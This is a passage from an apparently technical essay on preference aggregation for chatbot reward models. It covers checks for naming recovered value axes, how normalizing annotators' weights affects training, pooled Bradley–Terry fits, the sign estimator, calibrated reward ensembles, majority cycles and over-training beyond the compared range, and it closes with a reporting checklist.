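4. **Write new comparisons that vary the named value alone.** Match the replies in length, tone and quality, and use several writers. Write a second set that varies only the rival. Give both sets to annotators from the two ends of the axis. With 100 people at each end and ten pairs each, the standard error of the difference between the groups is about 2.2 percentage points, or somewhat more because one person's choices are related.
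5. **Check survey answers, within groups as well as overall.** Measure the value with questions that don't mention chatbots. If an axis tracks religious belief across five countries but in no single country, it may only separate the countries, much as the British axis separates government from opposition.
6. **Run the naming procedure on axes that mean nothing.** Include random directions and axes fitted to shuffled annotator IDs. If the procedure gives half of them a confident name, a confident name for the real axis is poor evidence. Try as many candidate names on the meaningless axes as on the real one.
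7. **Test for habits.** Reverse the order of the replies, and ask some annotators to take more time or to explain their choices. If the difference between the groups fades, the axis probably reflects how people judge.
8. **Repeat the test on new prompts and new response models.** This guards against names that hold only for one agenda, such as a dislike of sustainability that appears only where the subject is irrelevant.
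9. **Publish the name with its evidence, or use a number.** If the rival does equally well, "secular or short" is an honest name. If neither passes, call it "axis 2" and print the ten comparisons that discriminate most strongly at each end, so that readers can form their own view.

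## Using the recovered dimensions in a reward model

A developer who has estimated basis rewards and individual weights can train the chatbot on one reward that averages everyone's weights, a separate reward for each person or group, or a small set of rewards that rank responses differently from one another about as often as people do. Personal rewards make sense only if individual weights predict choices, which they did not on Community Alignment or PRISM. A single shared reward still depends on how the developer combines people's weights.

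Small differences in that combination can have large effects after training. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the usual objective favors high rewards but penalizes departures from the original model. In the ideal solution, the probability of each response is proportional to its original probability times exp(t × reward), where t is the strength of training. If one response's reward is 0.2 higher than another's, training multiplies its odds against the other by about 1.2 when t is 1, and by about 55 when t is 20.

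### Caring more or choosing more consistently

The direction of an annotator's weight vector w shows what the annotator prefers, and its length shows how reliably the annotator's choices follow that preference. The vector can be long because the annotator cares a lot or because the annotator makes few careless choices. If s is the amount of noise in the choices, the probability of choosing y₁ is F((V'Δ)'w/s). Doubling both w and s leaves this probability unchanged, so the data determine only the ratio w/s.

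Legislators also differ in how predictably they vote, because of local interests and personal quirks, but standard estimators assume they all respond equally to the modeled dimensions (Lauderdale 2010, *Unpredictable Voters in Ideal Point Estimation*). Lauderdale's model estimates a separate error variance for each legislator, and in simulations it recovered relative positions better than the standard model did.

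The item intercept α helps separate a legislator's position from their predictability. A moderate reliably votes Yea on a motion that nearly everyone supports, but an erratic legislator may not. A low-rank reward model has no α, so it lacks this information.

*Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes crowd-labeling models that give each annotator a multiplier on a shared set of scores. These models treat the multiplier as reliability and count consistent annotators more. That is sensible when everyone is trying to judge the same quality, but when people hold different values, it gives more weight to the values of the most consistent annotators.

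Suppose three annotators, Ana, Ben and Chloe, each have one weight for directness and another for warmth. Reply 1 is 1 point more direct than reply 2, and reply 2 is 1 point warmer than reply 1.

| | Weights (directness, warmth) | Chance of choosing reply 1 | Lead of reply 1, raw weights | Lead of reply 1, weights scaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (3, 0) | 95% | 3 | 1 |
| Ben | (−0.6, 0.8) | 20% | −1.4 | −1.4 |
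| Chloe | (0, 1) | 27% | −1 | −1 |
| Average | | | 0.2 | −0.47 |

Averaging the raw weights favors reply 1, and averaging the normalized weights favors reply 2. If Ana cares three times as much as the others, reply 1 produces more total satisfaction. If she cares no more than they do but her choices are a third as noisy, reply 2 produces more. Asking all three the same question many more times would not show which is true, because it would only measure the percentages in the table more precisely.

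To find out which explanation is right, the developer needs other evidence, such as pairs in which one reply has an obvious defect. If Chloe picks the defective reply a fifth of the time and Ana almost never does, Chloe is probably more careless, assuming that both mind the defect equally.

### Normalizing is a moral choice

Economists and philosophers have long doubted that anyone can compare the strength of different people's preferences. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) raises this problem for AI training. Doubling one person's reward function doesn't change that person's favorite policy, but it can change which policy has the highest total reward across people. The authors consider rescaling each person's reward so that the worst available policy scores 0 and the best scores 1, but they prefer voting methods that use only rankings. Rankings avoid the problem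 of scale by ignoring intensity, so a mild preference counts as much as a strong one.

Normalizing gives everyone equal influence only under a particular definition of equal influence. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked 26 people to compare possible results of a system for allocating donor hearts. The results differed on six goals, such as years of life gained and fairness to disadvantaged patients. The researchers averaged the 26 people's weights on these goals to get an objective for an allocation policy. They note that averaging requires a common normalization, such as scaling each person's weights to sum to 1 or scaling each weight vector to length 1.

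The two rules can lead to different decisions. Suppose one person cares only about the first goal and another cares equally about all six. Option X gains 1 point on the first goal, and option Y gains 1 point on each of the other five. If each person's weights sum to 1, adding the two people's scores gives X the win by 1.17 to 0.83. If each person's weight vector has length 1, Y wins by 2.04 to 1.41, because the second person's six weights now sum to 2.45.

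In a low-rank reward model, the length of w also depends on the arbitrary choice of basis rewards. The developer should therefore normalize a quantity that doesn't depend on that choice, such as the standard deviation of each annotator's predicted log-odds over a fixed set of comparisons. Normalizing can magnify noise, because an annotator with no real preference and only 19 choices gets a full-sized vector pointing in a random direction. Without normalization, a penalty that pulls such annotators toward the average reduces their influence. Reporting how often the raw and normalized averages pick different replies would show whether normalizing matters in practice.

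### What a pooled Bradley–Terry fit averages

A developer who fits one Bradley–Terry score to everyone's choices still makes these decisions implicitly, because the fit combines people's preferences by its own rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* argues more generally that training losses act as aggregation rules, often without anyone examining them as such.

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) uses an example with two groups to show how a pooled fit can give the higher score to the reply people value less on average. Suppose 70% of people prefer reply 1 by 1 point and 30% prefer reply 2 by 3 points. On average, reply 2 leads by 0.2. But under the logistic model, 73% of the first group and 5% of the second choose reply 1, which makes 53% overall, so the pooled fit scores reply 1 higher. If the second group's preference grows to 10 points, reply 2 leads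 by 2.3 on average, but reply 1 still gets 51% of the choices. The logistic curve is nearly flat beyond 3 points, so a stronger preference barely changes the second group's choices. Checking the fit would not reveal the error, because a single score for each reply can reproduce the 53% exactly.

Aouad and colleagues also derive how the pooled fit weights people when embedding differences follow a normal distribution. The fitted direction is an average of individual weight vectors, each multiplied by the average of p(1 − p), where p is that person's probability of choosing the first response. This multiplier is small for people who choose consistently. Their formula implies that as a person's vector grows, the multiplier shrinks toward zero, but its product with the vector's length levels off. The most consistent people therefore still influence the fit, although the researchers conclude that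 it ignores them in the limit. The table shows each person's influence relative to someone whose vector has length 1, when embedding differences are independent with variance 1.

| Length of weight vector | 1 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of raw weights | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Pooled Bradley–Terry fit | 1 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Average of normalized weights | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The pooled fit is therefore a compromise between the other two rules, though nobody chose it. For Ana, Ben and Chloe, it picks reply 2.

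With unlimited data and a separate, unconstrained score for each response, the pooled fit ranks responses by their Borda score, the chance that a random person prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative. The Borda score favors responses with broad, mild support, and adding near-copies of one response to the alternatives can change the ranking.

A linear reward fitted to pooled comparisons can rank one response above another that every annotator prefers, according to the survey by Halpern and colleagues. Averaging accurate individual weights avoids this, whether or not the weights are normalized first, because a response that scores higher under every annotator's weights also scores higher under their average.

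Asking each person the same question several times is another way to recover the average utilities. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) assumes that each person answers the same question d times, independently. The obvious estimate of a person's log-odds is infinite if they choose the same reply every time. One of the paper's methods instead uses H(W) − H(d − W), where W is the number of times they chose reply 1 and H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. If the true log-odds are 1, the average estimate is 0.82 when d = 3 and 0.99 when d = 10. The d needed to rank options correctly grows only as log(1/gap), where gap is the smallest difference between two options' average utilities. But the method assumes that everyone is equally consistent, so it does not show whether Ana cares more or makes fewer mistakes.

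### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues propose modifying the pooled fit in a way that needs neither annotator IDs nor repeated questions. Their sign estimator fits the reward to agree with as many choices as possible. Each prediction counts only as right or wrong, regardless of the size of the predicted difference in reward.

The method assumes that people's departures from the average reward are symmetric. For any pair of replies, a departure of a given size toward one must be as common as an equal departure toward the other. The reply most people choose then also has the higher average reward, so a model that predicts the majority's choice on every pair ranks replies correctly. Normally distributed weights satisfy this condition, but the 70–30 example violates it, and there the sign estimator also picks the wrong reply.

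The researchers tested the method on 200 simulated users. They prompted GPT-4o-mini with summaries of real Americans' survey answers and asked how likely each person would be to prefer one response over the other, for 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They then fitted a linear reward to each simulated user, treated those rewards as the truth and generated choices from them.

| | Pooled Bradley–Terry | Sign estimator |
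|---|---|---|
| Angle from the true average reward | 63° | 41° |
| Pairs ranked differently from the true average | 12% | 8% |

The researchers got this improvement without imposing symmetry on the users. The sign estimator also beat a method that uses users' identities to sort them into two, three or five groups. But one language model produced all 200 sets of preferences, and real people may differ in less symmetric ways. The number of errors is also harder to minimize than the usual loss, so the researchers used a smooth approximation. In theory, the sign estimator needs about eight times as much data to halve its angular error, while most estimators need four times as much.

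Even a perfect result would leave open the question of how to treat intensity. The target is the average of people's raw weights, in which consistent people count for more, and the method recovers only the direction of that average.

### Separate rewards and calibrated ensembles

Training a separate chatbot for each person avoids comparing one person's preferences with another's, but the scale of each person's reward still matters. The training formula multiplies the reward by t, so with the same t, the reward influences Ana's chatbot three times as strongly as Chloe's. A developer should normalize the rewards or tune t for each person. Training a chatbot for each group requires averaging rewards within the group, so the developer still faces the moral choice of how to weigh people's preferences against each other, though among fewer people.

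*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes a weighted ensemble of rewards. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the rewards that score the first higher have a share of the total weight equal to the share of annotators who prefer it. If 70% of annotators prefer the secular reply, rewards with 70% of the weight should score it higher. Only the order of the two scores counts, so a reward with a longer weight vector has no extra influence. A developer can train a chatbot on each reward and show users several answers, let them choose a chatbot, or draw one at random according to the ensemble weights.

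The researchers measure miscalibration by ε, the average squared gap between the two shares, and prove that an ensemble needs only on the order of 1/ε rewards, however many annotators there are. This is because, if we draw k annotators at random and give their true rewards equal weight, the expected squared gap is at most 1/(4k). Twenty-five annotators are enough for an ε of 0.01, a typical gap of 10 percentage points. The researchers also prove that a calibrated ensemble can leave out rewards that disagree with the population far more than necessary. This guarantee rules out almost no rewards when people are deeply divided, because even the best single reward then disagrees with many of their choices.

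Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally hard in general, so the researchers add one reward at a time, fitting each to the remaining error. On four datasets, ensembles of two to four rewards had lower calibration error than any single reward could achieve if it always predicted one winner with certainty. This is an easy test of prediction because one Bradley–Terry score can also predict a 70–30 split, although it cannot produce chatbots that disagree, as an ensemble can.

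The method needs several judgments per pair but no annotator IDs, so it cannot identify which opinions are held by the same person. In the earlier example, half the people chose a religious reply about loss and half chose a religious wedding reading. An ensemble could match both splits with one reward that scores the religious reply and the secular reading higher, and another that scores the secular reply and the religious reading higher, even if nobody has either combination of tastes. It could also represent indifferent people as two opposing groups. Building the ensemble from individual people's weights would keep each person's opinions together, provided that the weights pass the tests of whether they are real.

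Calibration on pairs also does not guarantee the right shares when people choose the best of three or more responses. The guarantee holds only on average over responses from the original model, so it may not hold for responses from the trained model.

### A median may not exist

If the members of a legislature have ideal points on one dimension and each prefers the nearer of two options, the median member's ideal point beats every other position in a majority vote. The median member and everyone to the left, who together make up more than half, prefer it to any option on its right, and the same reasoning applies to options on its left. If annotators have ideal points on a single value dimension, a developer can therefore aim for the median and know that no majority would prefer another position.

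Linear rewards have no ideal point, so if most people have a positive weight on warmth, the majority favors the warmest response available.

With two dimensions, for any response there is generally another that a majority prefers. Suppose three people's ideal points form a triangle. Any response lies off at least one of the three lines that join two ideal points. Moving it to the nearest point on that line brings it closer to both of those ideal points, so two of the three people prefer the new response. But the new response lies off another of the lines, so a different majority prefers to move it again.

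The survey by Halpern and colleagues describes cycles in which a majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C and another prefers C to A, even though each person's preferences are consistent. One solution is to choose a response at random, using probabilities that no other response or mixture of responses can beat on average. When the three majorities are equally large, each response has a one-third chance of being chosen. An averaged reward always produces a ranking, which can hide that most people would prefer another response to the top-ranked one.

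### Training beyond the compared range

The second dimension of congressional voting represented different issues in different periods, so a member's score estimated from votes on one set of issues may not predict their votes on another. Dimensions recovered from preference data similarly depend on which responses people compared, and training a language model with the reward model makes the problem worse by producing responses unlike any in those comparisons.

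The annotator from the earlier example wants 200 words and has utility −(ℓ − 2)² for a reply of ℓ hundred words. Suppose the original chatbot's replies average 100 words, with a standard deviation of 30. In that range, longer replies are nearly always better, and a linear reward of about 2 points per hundred words fits the choices well. If lengths are normally distributed, training at strength t raises the average length by 18t words.

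| Strength of training, t | Average length | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 words | −1.09 |
| 5 | 190 words | −0.10 |
| 20 | 460 words | −6.85 |

At t = 20, the annotator is much worse off than before training, although the reward model's score keeps rising. A squared term would help, but choices among short replies give little information about where the peak is.

A similar problem affects directions along which the compared responses hardly differed. Eldagla and colleagues fitted two models to separate halves of their annotators. The models gave existing responses similar scores, although their reward directions differed widely. Strong training could therefore push a chatbot in different directions depending on which model the developer used. Developers would catch this early if they trained in short rounds and collected new comparisons of the chatbot's latest responses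 after each round.

### What to report

Anyone who trains a chatbot on recovered value dimensions should publish enough for others to judge them:

- Data: how many people took part, how many separate decisions the median person made, how many pairs several people judged, and who or what wrote the prompts and responses.
- Utility form: whether rewards are linear or have a peak, what alternative the developer tested, and the range of each important feature in the compared responses.
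- Anchors: the people, reference pairs or rotation rule that fixed the axes, and how often the sign came out the same in refits.
- Rank: the number of basis rewards, the held-out improvement from the last one added, and what the next would have changed.
- Stability: agreement between random starts and between halves of the annotators, for both reward directions and predicted scores.
- Naming evidence: the strongest rival name, how both names did on new comparisons, and whether the same procedure also gave confident names to meaningless axes.
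- Aggregation: the rule for combining people, the scale on which it puts their weights, and the share of comparisons whose winner changes under another reasonable rule.
- Training: its strength, how far the new responses fall outside the compared range on each axis, and whether people prefer them in fresh comparisons.
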